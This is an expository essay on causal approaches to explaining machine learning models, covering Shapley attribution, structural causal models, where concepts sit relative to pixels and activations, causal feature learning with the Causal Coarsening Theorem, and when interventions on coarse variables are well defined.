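# Concepts and raw inputs in causal explanations of machine learning models

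## Attribution, causal graphs and three places for a concept

A machine learning model is a function that turns an input into an output. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of thousands of pixels and returns a number, such as the probability that the picture shows a young person. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for finding out why a model returned a particular output. Many of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it.

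Some explanations use the raw input X, meaning the variables fed to the model, such as pixels, tokens (words or pieces of words) or table columns. Others use concepts Z, such as "grey hair" in a photograph or "good food" in a restaurant review. People recognise concepts easily, but concepts are not variables in the input. Anyone who uses grey hair to explain an output therefore has to state how grey hair relates to the pixels. It may be a cause of the pixels, a function of them, or a variable inside the network that processes them. This choice determines how to experiment on the concept and, as a small example below shows, how large the concept's effect on the output Ŷ is.

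### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution divides a model's output, or a change in it, among variables. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) sets out the standard form. A trained model f takes a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a real number, and the method assigns each component xᵢ a score φᵢ so that the scores together account for f(x). For example, if a credit model computes 2 × income + savings, its output for an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 4 is 10. The method attributes 6 to income and 4 to savings.

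The division is less obvious when inputs interact. Suppose that another credit model gives 6 points for a high income alone, nothing for high savings alone, and 10 points for both. Neither input produces the last 4 points without the other. A popular way to split them is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. The members are called players, and v(S) denotes what a subset S of the players earns. Let the n players join one at a time, in some ordering π, and let P be the set of players who arrive before player i. The Shapley value of player i is the average, over all n! orderings, of what i adds on arrival:

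$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

The credit example has two orderings. If income comes first, it adds 6 and savings add 4. If savings come first, they add nothing and income adds 10. The averages are 8 for income and 2 for savings, which again sum to 10.

Many orderings place the same players before i, so it is also possible to group the terms by subset. Each subset S without player i then carries the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives both forms and recalls Shapley's theorem that no other rule satisfies four axioms together:

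- efficiency: the scores sum to the total;
- symmetry: players who contribute alike receive alike;
- null player: a player who never adds anything receives zero;
- linearity: the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

The same work generalizes the uniform average to a family of scores called random order values, in which some orderings can have more weight than others or be excluded.

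*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this rule into wide use for explaining single predictions. Its framework, SHAP, treats the input features as players. The paper also shows that six existing attribution methods belong to one class in which only one solution has a set of desirable properties. Exact computation is slow because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The theorem does not specify the function v, so the user must supply it. Because a model needs a value for every input, the user must decide what a feature's "absence" means, and that decision requires some causal vocabulary.

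### Structural causal models, interventions and confounding

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms follow a probability distribution and stand for everything outside the model. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, a model of an apartment could have three variables: the weather outside, the heating and the warmth indoors. The weather influences whether the occupants switch the heating on, and the weather and the heating both influence the warmth.

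An intervention, written do(Z = z), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) uses heating to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. The probability that an apartment is warm if one sees the heating on differs from the probability that it gets warm if one turns the heating on. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose half of all days are cold and the heating runs on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild ones. The chance of a warm apartment is as follows.

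| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mild day | 1.0 | 0.9 |

An observer who only records the heating and the warmth finds the apartment warm 82% of the time whether the heating is on or off, and may conclude that the heating does nothing. Someone who sets the switch without regard to the weather finds it warm 90% of the time with the heating on and 50% with it off. The results differ because of confounding, an association between two variables that comes from a common cause, in this case the weather. Cold days make people turn on the heating and also cool the apartment, and in these figures the resulting association exactly cancels the heating's effect.

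The total effect of a variable runs through all paths in the graph, while the direct effect is the part that passes through no other variable in the graph. If the heating raises the temperature by 6 degrees, but the occupants respond by opening a window that lowers it by 2, the total effect is 4 degrees and the direct effect is 6. The direct effect depends on which variables the graph includes, so in a graph that omits the window, the direct effect of the heating is 4 degrees.

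The same distinction changes the scores of real classifiers. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to label celebrity portraits as attractive or not. For young women without makeup whom the network had labelled not attractive, they estimated the probability that adding makeup would reverse the label. The estimate was 0.410 when their causal graph let makeup also change the appearance of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when only makeup changed.

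*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two things an absent feature might mean in the Shapley value. The conditional version of v(S) averages the model's output over the cases where the features in S have their observed values, which corresponds to seeing. The interventional version fixes the features in S and draws the remaining ones from their overall distribution, which corresponds to doing.

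Suppose a model returns x₁ and never uses x₂, on data where x₁ is a fair coin toss and x₂ always equals x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by one half. The interventional version assigns all of that half to x₁. The conditional version assigns a quarter to each, because seeing x₂ reveals x₁. Users who want to know what the function computes will find the conditional attribution misleading, but those who want to know which columns carry information about the output may prefer it.

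### One picture and three places for a bar

A simple example from *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) helps compare the places a concept can occupy. It uses black-and-white images whose content depends on hidden switches outside them. When one of the switches is on, the image contains a horizontal bar, a complete row of black pixels, at a random position. Chalupka and colleagues study how such images influence the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine. In what follows, the behaviour is the output Ŷ of a trained network whose only input is the image.

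**The bar as a switch in the world.** The graph is Z → X → Ŷ. To set the bar to 1, someone flips the switch before the image is made, and the image-making process then produces a new image. Because the position of the bar is random, the intervention yields a distribution of images, and the effect on Ŷ is an average. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) argues that the arrow runs from Z to X because a mechanism produces the pixels, given the objects, the lighting and the camera.

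They also point out that one of the two arrows is better understood than the other. Anyone who has the network can compute the arrow from image to output exactly. The arrow from concept to image may represent all the real-world events that lead to a photograph of a street, or a controlled procedure such as pasting one fixed picture of a car into a scene. The effect of a concept therefore depends on which process the arrow represents.

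**The bar as a function of the pixels.** Here Z = τ(X), where τ is a rule that returns 1 if the image contains a complete black row and 0 otherwise. Setting the bar to 1 means editing the image file to blacken a row, which doesn't move the switch in the world. No causal arrow runs from the pixels to the bar, because the pixels make up the bar, a relation called constitution. The bar can't change unless at least one pixel does. The instruction to set the bar to 1 is also incomplete, because there are at least ten ways to carry it out in an image with ten rows.

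**The bar as an activation in the network.** A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) treats the layers and outputs as the variables of an SCM, with the particular input as the outside circumstance. Suppose that a unit takes a high value when the image contains a bar. Setting the bar to 1 then means stopping the computation at that layer, overwriting the unit with its high value and letting the later layers finish, without adding a bar to the image or the world. If the high value is the one the unit takes on another image, this is called an interchange intervention.

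Unlike the other two, this third place requires determining empirically which activation, if any, represents the bar. Bjøru and colleagues describe the common approach, which is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from a layer's activations. The probe's coefficients then give a direction in that layer. If the probe predicts well, this indicates that the layer contains information about the bar, but not that later layers use it.

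The three interventions can produce three different numbers for the same picture and network. In one example, the switch that creates the bar also dims the lamp over the scene. The network adds up three units. Units A and B each respond to a complete black row, and unit D responds to a dark picture. Each active unit contributes 0.3 to the output. The starting image is bright and has no bar, so the output is 0.

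| Place of the bar | How someone sets it to 1 | Units that become active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in the world | Flips the switch and takes a new picture | A, B, D | 0.9 |
| Function of the pixels | Blackens one row of the image | A, B | 0.6 |
| Activation in the network | Overwrites unit A | A | 0.3 |

These numbers are all correct. The 0.9 depends partly on how the lamp is wired, and the same network in a building with separate switches would give 0.6. The 0.3 depends partly on which unit the researcher happened to find, and overwriting B as well would raise it to 0.6. The first two rows agree only if the switch changes nothing in the image except the bar. The last two agree only if the chosen activation carries everything the network computes from the bar.

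*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns that it is easy to overlook the difference between a model's causal structure and that of the phenomenon it models. In the example, the lamp belongs to the phenomenon and the three units to the model. The warning also applies to labels, because a prediction Ŷ always depends causally on the pixels, but the true attribute rarely does. Editing grey hair into a portrait may change the predicted age but not the person's actual age.

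### Internal and external causes

A recent survey of the field also uses the division between the model and the world. Anna Rodum Bjøru's doctoral thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, rests in part on a systematic literature review, which Bjøru and co-workers published in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2026. The review sorts post-hoc methods into three types. Observational methods work from associations. Internally causal methods study the direct effect of the model's input features on its output, and externally causal methods study the indirect effect of high-level, real-world concepts.

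"Internal" in this classification refers to the raw inputs, not to hidden activations, as a reader who knows the neural network literature might expect. In the review's sense, blackening a row of pixels is an internal intervention and flipping the switch is an external one. Overwriting a hidden unit fits neither definition, because the unit is not an input feature or a concept in the world.

The review regards externally causal methods as the promising direction, arguing that they can answer counterfactual questions in terms people understand. It uses "counterfactual" in the strict causal sense, meaning what the output would have been for the same case if one variable had taken another value and the consequences had followed. In XAI, the word usually covers any similar input that receives a different output. Changing pixels one by one generates such inputs without regard to what would have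 happened in the world.

Using concepts instead of pixels introduces confounding. Goyal and colleagues note that there is none at the pixel level, because the pixels of a single image completely determine a fixed network's output. But if cars and bicycles tend to appear in the same photographs, the presence of a car will be associated with the output "bicycle" even when erasing the car would not change that output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* identifies the same trade-off: pixels are poor units of explanation, but existing causal approaches assume no unmeasured confounding, and that assumption fails when the units are larger features.

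The external method of Bjøru and colleagues needs a causal model over the concepts and a generator that turns concept values and leftover variation into an image. It also requires the concepts to be independent of that leftover variation. Exact counterfactual answers require the full equations of the causal model, which Bjøru and colleagues state cannot be learned from any amount of observational or experimental data. Someone has to provide the equations from knowledge of the subject. If that knowledge is partial, the method can still return an interval. For the makeup example above, the interval was 0.401 to 0.442, which is narrow but still depends on the assumed graph.

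### Whether a causal model is the ground truth

Karimi argues that explanations have a ground truth, a correct answer against which to check them, and that it is the structural causal model (SCM) governing the relevant system. Many researchers have concluded that no ground truth exists, because explanation methods disagree. The paper groups the aims of XAI into six questions: two about the data (what explains its distribution, and which factors generate it), two about the model (how it transforms inputs, and how its internal mechanisms work) and two about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed for another input). One theorem is that access to the true SCM is sufficient to answer all six questions, assuming no cycles and no unmeasured confounders. A second is that such access is also necessary, in that any other SCM gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

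The theorems are less surprising than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true SCM predicts, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. The proof of necessity assumes that for any two different SCMs under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers, which is very close to the conclusion. Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies with a comparison to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible in principle. Researchers rarely have access to it, but it defines what they are approximating. The comparison is a fair defence of the theorems as a definition of the target, but the theorems are not evidence that any existing method comes close to it.

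The paper discusses another objection, that people may ask questions that are hard to express with a fixed list of variables, such as what would have happened if an object had not been there at all, or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough when the purpose is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

Where concepts belong depends on what "relevant" means in Karimi's thesis. Questions about bias in the environment refer to an SCM of the world, while questions about architecture refer to one of the network. Anyone who has the network's weights has its full SCM, but that may contain billions of variables. The SCM of the world can be only partly known, because different graphs can fit the same observations and hidden common causes can mislead the search for the right one. Karimi argues that even a perfect SCM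 of the pixels would not help most people much until someone translated it into concepts at a suitable level of detail, and that no single division into variables is correct for every purpose. A causal model can therefore determine the correct answer once someone has decided what "bar" refers to, but that decision has to come from outside the model.

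## Concepts as functions of the input

A rule that returns 1 whenever an image has a completely black row defines a concept using only the image, not the switch that produced the row or the network that will read it. Chalupka and colleagues developed a theory of such concepts in a 2014 preprint, published in 2015 at the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to know which functions of an image cause a behaviour, and how a researcher can find them without guessing in advance that bars matter. The behaviour can be anything an image influences, such as a neuron firing or a person deciding to pack an umbrella after looking at a barometer. The theory suits behaviours like these, but it loses most of its content when the behaviour is a trained classifier's output.

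### Why features need their own definition of an intervention

Pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table. Chalupka and colleagues distinguish constitution from causation by whether the two things can change independently. An open window can cool an apartment while the heating stays on, so the heating and the warmth are separate enough for one to cause the other. A bar in an image cannot change independently of its pixels, so the pixels constitute the bar rather than cause it.

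An ordinary intervention changes one variable and leaves all others alone, except those the change affects. This is clear enough for smoking and lung cancer, which are separate things. Two features of an image, however, may depend on the same pixels. If one feature is the average brightness and the other is the presence of a certain shape, brightening the image may erase the shape. Setting the brightness is therefore not a well-defined intervention until someone specifies what should happen to the shape.

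In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) describe the same difficulty with race and gender. Critics of causal models of discrimination argue that a person's other features partly constitute their race, so no study can isolate the effect of race. One reply is to treat race as a coarse variable defined over those features. This makes the theory of visual causes relevant outside vision.

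### Two bars and one cause

The full version of the bar example has two hidden switches, each independently on half the time. One puts a horizontal bar in the image, and the other puts in a vertical bar, a complete column of black pixels. Whether a behaviour T occurs (T = 1) depends on whether the image contains a horizontal bar. It also depends directly on the vertical bar's switch, but not on the vertical bar itself.

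In Chalupka's doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), T always occurs if the image has a horizontal bar and the vertical bar's switch is on. It occurs two thirds of the time with the horizontal bar alone, one third of the time with the switch alone, and never with neither.

An image manipulation, written man(X = x), replaces the current image with x and changes nothing else, so the switches stay as they were. Let h range over the states of the hidden switches. The probability of T after seeing an image and the probability after inserting it are:

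$$P(T\mid X=x)=\sum_h P(T\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x)$$

$$P(T\mid \mathrm{man}(X=x))=\sum_h P(T\mid x,h)\,P(h)$$

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. Someone who sees a vertical bar can infer that its switch is on, but painting a bar into the image gives no information about the switch, which is still on half the time. For an image with only a vertical bar, the probability of T is 1/3 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The probability is therefore 1/3 when the bar is observed, but about 0.17, the average of the two values, when it is painted in.

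| Bars in the image | Probability of T on seeing it | Probability of T on inserting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 0.83 |

The observational partition groups images that have the same P(T | X = x). In the example it has four classes, one for each row. The causal partition groups images that have the same P(T | man(X = x)). In the example it has two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause C as a variable with one value for each causal class. The spurious correlate S distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class. Here C is whether the image has a horizontal bar, and S is whether it has a vertical one. The definitions don't depend on bars, so they also apply to patterns that nobody has named or thought of.

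Together, C and S contain everything in the image that helps to predict T. Any other variable that predicts T equally well has at least as much entropy, meaning that specifying its value takes at least as much information. But C can still carry some non-causal information. Suppose an image is either all black or all white, and a hidden variable influences both the image and T. Each partition then has two classes, so S adds no distinctions, yet the probability of T after observing a black image still differs from its probability after an intervention that makes the image black. The partitions therefore show which images have the same effect without removing confounding from the observed frequencies.

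Chalupka and colleagues use these variables to define do(C = c) as replacing the image with one for which C equals c and S keeps its old value, for example by adding a horizontal bar without changing a vertical one. This may not be possible for some images. When it is possible, the choice of replacement image makes no difference to T, because all the images in a causal class have the same effect. Interventions on other coarse variables are equally clear only if those variables meet consistency conditions.

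### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal partition by brute force would require an experiment on every image, and even at ten by ten pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images. Observational data are usually easier to collect. In the example, each observational class lies entirely within one causal class, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. A researcher who knows this needs only four experiments, one on an image from each observational class, and can apply each result to the whole class.

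According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition. The original statement of the theorem contained an error, and Chalupka gives a corrected version. It applies to the set of joint distributions of hidden variables, images and behaviour that share a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, which groups images that are equally likely under every state of the hidden variables. Within this set, the exceptions have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume, so the exceptions are like a line drawn on a square, which has no area.

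The heating example from the previous section is one of the exceptions. "On" and "off" share an observational class but belong to different causal classes, which is possible only because of an exact cancellation. If the heating had run on 91% of cold days instead of 90%, the observed frequencies of a warm apartment would have been 82.0% and 82.7%, and the two settings would have been in separate observational classes.

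The proof turns this intuition into algebra. Write α for the probability of T given a hidden state and an image, β for the probability of an image given a hidden state, and γ for the probability of a hidden state. Two images x and y violate the theorem if they have different effects but the same observed probability of T:

$$\frac{\sum_h \alpha_{h,x}\,\beta_{x,h}\,\gamma_h}{\sum_h \beta_{x,h}\,\gamma_h}=\frac{\sum_h \alpha_{h,y}\,\beta_{y,h}\,\gamma_h}{\sum_h \beta_{y,h}\,\gamma_h}$$

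Multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial equation. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, so one case in which the equation fails is enough. If all the probability falls on a single hidden state h, the equation reduces to α(h, x) = α(h, y). This must fail for some h, because otherwise the two images would have the same effect, contrary to the assumption. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero. Huang and colleagues sketch the proof of the corrected theorem, which holds α and β fixed and varies γ. They extend the result to continuous outcomes by binning them.

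It is debatable how reassuring "almost all" should be. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, note that the result matters only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as the right way to weigh possible distributions. Chalupka concedes that, by the same measure, two different images are also infinitely unlikely to have exactly the same effect, and without such equalities there would be no coarse variables to find. The thesis responds by assuming that nature does contain coarse causes, so that equal effects are systematic and exact cancellations are accidents. This assumption is reasonable for a scientist looking for simple causes, but the theorem does not support it.

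### Learning to edit images

Once the visual cause is known, a manipulator function can change it. Given an image x and a desired causal class c, the function returns the closest image in that class:

$$M(x,c)=\arg\min_{x':\,C(x')=c} d(x,x')$$

The user chooses the distance d, and Chalupka and colleagues used Euclidean distance between pixel values. Making the smallest change is only a heuristic for leaving other features alone, because the function doesn't check whether S has changed.

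The learning procedure starts with a neural network trained to predict causal classes. An algorithm then edits images so that the network assigns them a new class, with a penalty for large edits. The experimenter shows the edited images to the person, animal or machine under study, records the true response, adds the results to the training data and retrains the network. Each round corrects cases in which the network only appeared to have found the cause.

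The first experiment used data from the bar example with about 3% of pixels replaced by noise. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. Almost 40% of the edits failed to change the cause after the first round, and about 6% failed after twenty rounds. The final manipulator added and removed horizontal bars but not vertical ones, although the vertical bars were strongly correlated with the behaviour.

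The second experiment used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the behaviour was whether a person recognises a given digit. Ten networks, one per digit, each edited 1,000 images to add or remove that digit. Five online annotators labelled each of the 10,000 edited images, and the majority vote set the label. The error again fell over successive rounds, but the edits became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 requires changing whole strokes. Chalupka and colleagues chose tasks that were simple for computer vision even in 2014 and presented them as illustrations of the theory.

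Chalupka later applied causal partitions to winds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. The algorithm grouped the data into patterns that included westerly winds and El Niño, without being given those categories. Because there were no experiments, the link between the wind and temperature patterns remained a causal hypothesis. *QCC-WM* (2026), which constructs coarse variables for a model that predicts how scenes change after an action, cites causal partitions as earlier work.

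### When the behaviour is a classifier's output

A neuron may respond to hunger as well as to an image, but a trained classifier's output, Ŷ = f(X), depends only on the image. Observing an image x and setting the input to x therefore give the same output probabilities, 1 for f(x) and 0 for every other output. The observational and causal partitions are then identical, so there is no difference between them for a spurious correlate to capture.

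The visual cause of the output is then only another name for the output. If a network labels portraits "young" or "old", one causal class contains all the portraits it labels "young" and the other contains the rest. Saying that the network returned "young" because the portrait belongs to the first class explains nothing. If the behaviour is instead the network's numerical score, almost every image may have its own score and so its own class, which is the trivial case that Huang and colleagues warn about.

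The partition can also merge concepts that people would want to keep separate. The example network in the previous section added 0.6 to its score for a bar and 0.3 for a dark picture, so the four combinations of bar and darkness had four different scores. If darkness also added 0.6, a bright picture with a bar and a dark picture without one would both score 0.6. They would share a causal class that can only be described as "a bar or darkness, but not both". The partition would therefore lose the distinction needed for an explanation that cites the bar.

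Numair Sani, Daniel Malinsky and Ilya Shpitser encountered this problem when they looked for ways to extract concepts automatically for classifiers of birds and chest X-rays. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, they object that a manipulator function for a classifier only finds the smallest set of pixel edits that changes the output. Several counterfactual methods already do that. They add that the function returns an edited image, but they need a label they can apply to other images. Given a photograph of an oriole, the function returns a slightly different photograph, and the changed pixels need not correspond to anything in bird anatomy.

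Adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still alter a network's output, make the objection more serious. In the digit experiment, human annotators judged the edited images, so an invisible change counted as a failure and the next round of training corrected it. When the behaviour is the classifier's own output, the same change counts as a complete success because it changes the visual cause as the theory defines it.

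This does not affect the theory's use with people and animals, where hidden common causes are a real concern. For a classifier, the partitions coincide only at the level of whole images, so named concepts can still be confounded.

### The missing constraint

Several proposals extend the causal partition, and most of them address how many classes it has. Huang and colleagues allow classes whose members have only approximately equal effects. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) treats the search for a coarse variable as a compression problem. If the compressed variable has exactly as many values as there are causal classes, and the objective counts only information about effects, every optimal solution is the causal partition. For a deterministic classifier, the classes in that partition are again the output classes.

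Researchers can simplify the effect as well as the cause. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) simulate 100 neurons. Some of them respond to a horizontal bar with a joint pulse and to a vertical bar with a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The full causal partition has four classes, but a researcher interested only in the pulse can merge them into two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. The vertical bar does not count as a cause of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse in an image with a vertical bar is 0.8 if there is also a horizontal bar and 0 if there isn't.

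This method recovers recognisable concepts because the neurons respond to them in separable ways. The output of a bird classifier that returns one species does not separate concepts in this way. If a user merges the outputs "sparrow" and "warbler", the corresponding cause is the set of images that the network labels as either.

Kinney and Watson argue that what is missing is a purpose. In their invented example, smoking one brand of cigarettes gives a 2.6% chance of dying before fifty and smoking other brands gives 2.4%, so the causal partition separates the brands. It also merges death before fifty with death after ninety, because the two are equally probable under every smoking habit in the example. Kinney and Watson therefore add utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for a particular person. They merge two actions if both are best for that person or if neither is,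 and two outcomes if the person values them equally. This merges the brands and separates the two ages of death. The resulting cause has at most two values, the best actions and the rest, which may be enough for a decision but is very little for an explanation.

A classifier's users mostly need a concept whose values they can recognise in new images. Neither partition can guarantee this, because both depend only on how T responds. Sani and colleagues observe a trade-off between features that people can interpret and features that an algorithm derives from data, and conclude that human judgement may be indispensable. Their method begins with human annotations.

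Starting from a human concept reverses the order of the theory. Someone first fixes the rule τ, for example by labelling images as showing grey hair or not, and then asks how the output depends on it. Images with the same label can then receive different outputs, which the causal partition rules out by construction. The effect of an edit that adds grey hair can therefore depend on which grey-haired image it produces.

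### Whether an input causes an output

Both the theory and the objection of Sani and colleagues treat the arrow from image to output as causal. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that it isn't. Textbooks present a model as a mathematical function fitted to data, and explanations of a model are meant to help people understand that function. A model is also software, which several recent philosophical accounts treat as an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. Bugs and hardware faults are departures from this specification. Electrical events on a chip cause one another, but on this view they belong to a particular run and are not what explainable AI is meant to explain.

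Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of the causal framework, including explanations that describe what the output would have been for a different input. James Woodward's widely used account of causation requires an intervention to set a variable, to override whatever else would determine it, to affect the outcome only through that variable, and to be independent of other influences on the outcome. Buijsman finds that a change to a model's input meets all these conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them.

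The direction of explanation is harder to preserve. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around. Mathematical dependence can run both ways, and some methods calculate the nearest input for any desired output. Buijsman appeals to the order of execution to establish the direction. Every implementation has to process the input before it produces the output, and overwriting the output during a run does not change the input.

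A defender of the causal reading can reply that this concedes the main point. On Woodward's account, as Sani and colleagues summarise it, X helps explain Y if some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y under suitable conditions. People who test a classifier change the input on a real machine and record what happens. If such changes satisfy the conditions for interventions, and their direction comes from the causal order of events in the machine, there is little reason to call the explanation non-causal. The numbers for every edit and attribution score are also the same on both readings, as long as the software and hardware work correctly.

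The case for the mathematical reading is stronger when the explanation is a general result. Buijsman discusses a theorem showing that, outside special cases, no risk score can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. The theorem explains why developers keep facing the same trade-off between them, but it doesn't describe a sequence of steps in which someone could intervene.

The disagreement also affects where to draw the line between causation and constitution. Mathematically, the rule τ that detects a bar and the network f that returns a prediction are both functions of the same pixels, so neither τ(x) nor f(x) can change while x and the function stay the same. By the test of independent change, the prediction would then be a feature of the image, just as the bar is. On a running computer, however, a technician can overwrite the stored prediction without changing the image,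 whereas removing the bar always means changing pixels. The image can therefore count as a cause of the prediction if "prediction" refers to a value that a machine computes and stores.

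## When an intervention on a coarse variable is well defined

Suppose a model takes two binary inputs and returns f = 2x₁ + x₂, and the coarse variable Z = x₁ + x₂ counts how many inputs are 1. Z can be set to 0 or 2 in only one way each, but it can be set to 1 in two ways. Setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives an output of 2, while setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives an output of 1. If the first setting is used 80% of the time and the second 20%, the average output is 1.8. Setting Z to 1 therefore has no single effect on the output, even though the model is fully known and has no noise or confounding.

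If the model returns x₁ + x₂ instead, both ways of setting Z to 1 give an output of 1 and the ambiguity disappears. In general, suppose that do(Z = z) can produce any input x for which τ(x) = z. The result is unambiguous if and only if f gives one value on all inputs that share a value of Z:

$$\tau(x)=\tau(x')\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=f(x')$$

When this condition holds, there is a function g with f(x) = g(τ(x)), so anyone who knows g can predict the effect of setting Z without looking at the inputs. Otherwise, at least two inputs give Z the same value but produce different outputs.

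The condition is hard to meet for a classifier, because Z alone must determine the output. Grey hair alone does not determine a predicted age, so a coarse description usually needs several concepts. In the example network from the first section, a bar added 0.6 to the output and a dark picture added 0.3. An image with a bar can have an output of 0.6 or 0.9, so the bar alone fails the condition. The bar and the darkness together satisfy it, and setting the bar while keeping the darkness fixed is well defined.

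Limiting how people may change the inputs can also remove the ambiguity. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves a theorem about a group of units in a linear model, where unit i has its own input, a slope βᵢ and a weight wᵢ. The coarse variables are the weighted means of the inputs and of the outcomes. Let sᵢ be the change in the input of unit i. If the permitted changes form a linear space, the effect of changing the mean input is well defined exactly when a single number b makes this sum zero for every permitted change:

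$$\sum_i w_i(\beta_i-b)\,s_i=0$$

If every change to the inputs is permitted, someone can change unit i's input alone, so every βᵢ must equal b. If the only permitted changes shift all inputs by the same amount, b always exists and is the weighted average of the slopes. For example, suppose two equally weighted units have slopes of 2 and 1. The mean input falls by 1 if both inputs fall by 1, if only the first falls by 2, or if only the second falls by 2. The mean outcome falls by 1.5, 2 and 1 respectively.

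### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), describe the same problem in medicine. In their hypothetical example, low-density cholesterol (LDL) causes heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HDL) prevents it, but researchers are unaware of this and measure only total blood cholesterol.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
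|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Setting total cholesterol to medium may lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the diet or drug. Neither intervention produces the rate of about 61% found among people who already have medium total cholesterol, which is an average of the two risks weighted by how common each mixture of HDL and LDL is.

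A randomised trial of one diet measures the effect of that diet, but its results don't show whether another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol would have had the opposite effect on heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that diet experiments reached contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single number for the effect misleading. They would accept the full range of possible effects, a prior distribution over the underlying mixtures, or "can't tell".

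They also change the numbers so that both mixtures with medium total cholesterol give a 30% risk of heart disease. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. An intervention can therefore be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. Similarly, a concept may have a definite effect on a classifier's predicted label but not on its numerical score.

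Even a full list of the component values may not specify the intervention. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that do(A = a), for an aggregate A, can mean fixing each component from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes, or enforcing only the total, which lets those causes still influence the mixture. If genes affect both a person's mixture of cholesterol types and their risk of heart disease, enforcing only the total leaves that confounding in place.

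### Exact transformations

The condition f = g(τ(x)) covers a single deterministic function. Rubenstein and colleagues extend the idea to whole causal models, with noise and many possible interventions. They start with a low-level model, a coarse model, an abstraction map τ and a set of allowed low-level interventions. A second map, ω, assigns a coarse intervention to each low-level one. In the opening example, ω would send both do(x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) and do(x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) to do(Z = 1). The coarse model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed intervention i,

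$$\tau\big(P_{\text{low}}^{\,do(i)}\big)=P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

The left side of the equation is the distribution we get by intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result with τ. The right side is the distribution we get by translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model. The two distributions must be the same, in which case mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. If f = 2x₁ + x₂, the left side gives an output of 2 for one intervention and 1 for the other, but the right side is the same for both, so no coarse model can satisfy the equation.

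Dropping one of the two interventions from the allowed set may not be enough. The set usually also includes doing nothing, and the coarse model has to reproduce the data in that case too. If both kinds of input occur naturally, the output will sometimes be 1 when Z = 1, which conflicts with a coarse model in which setting Z to 1 always gives an output of 2.

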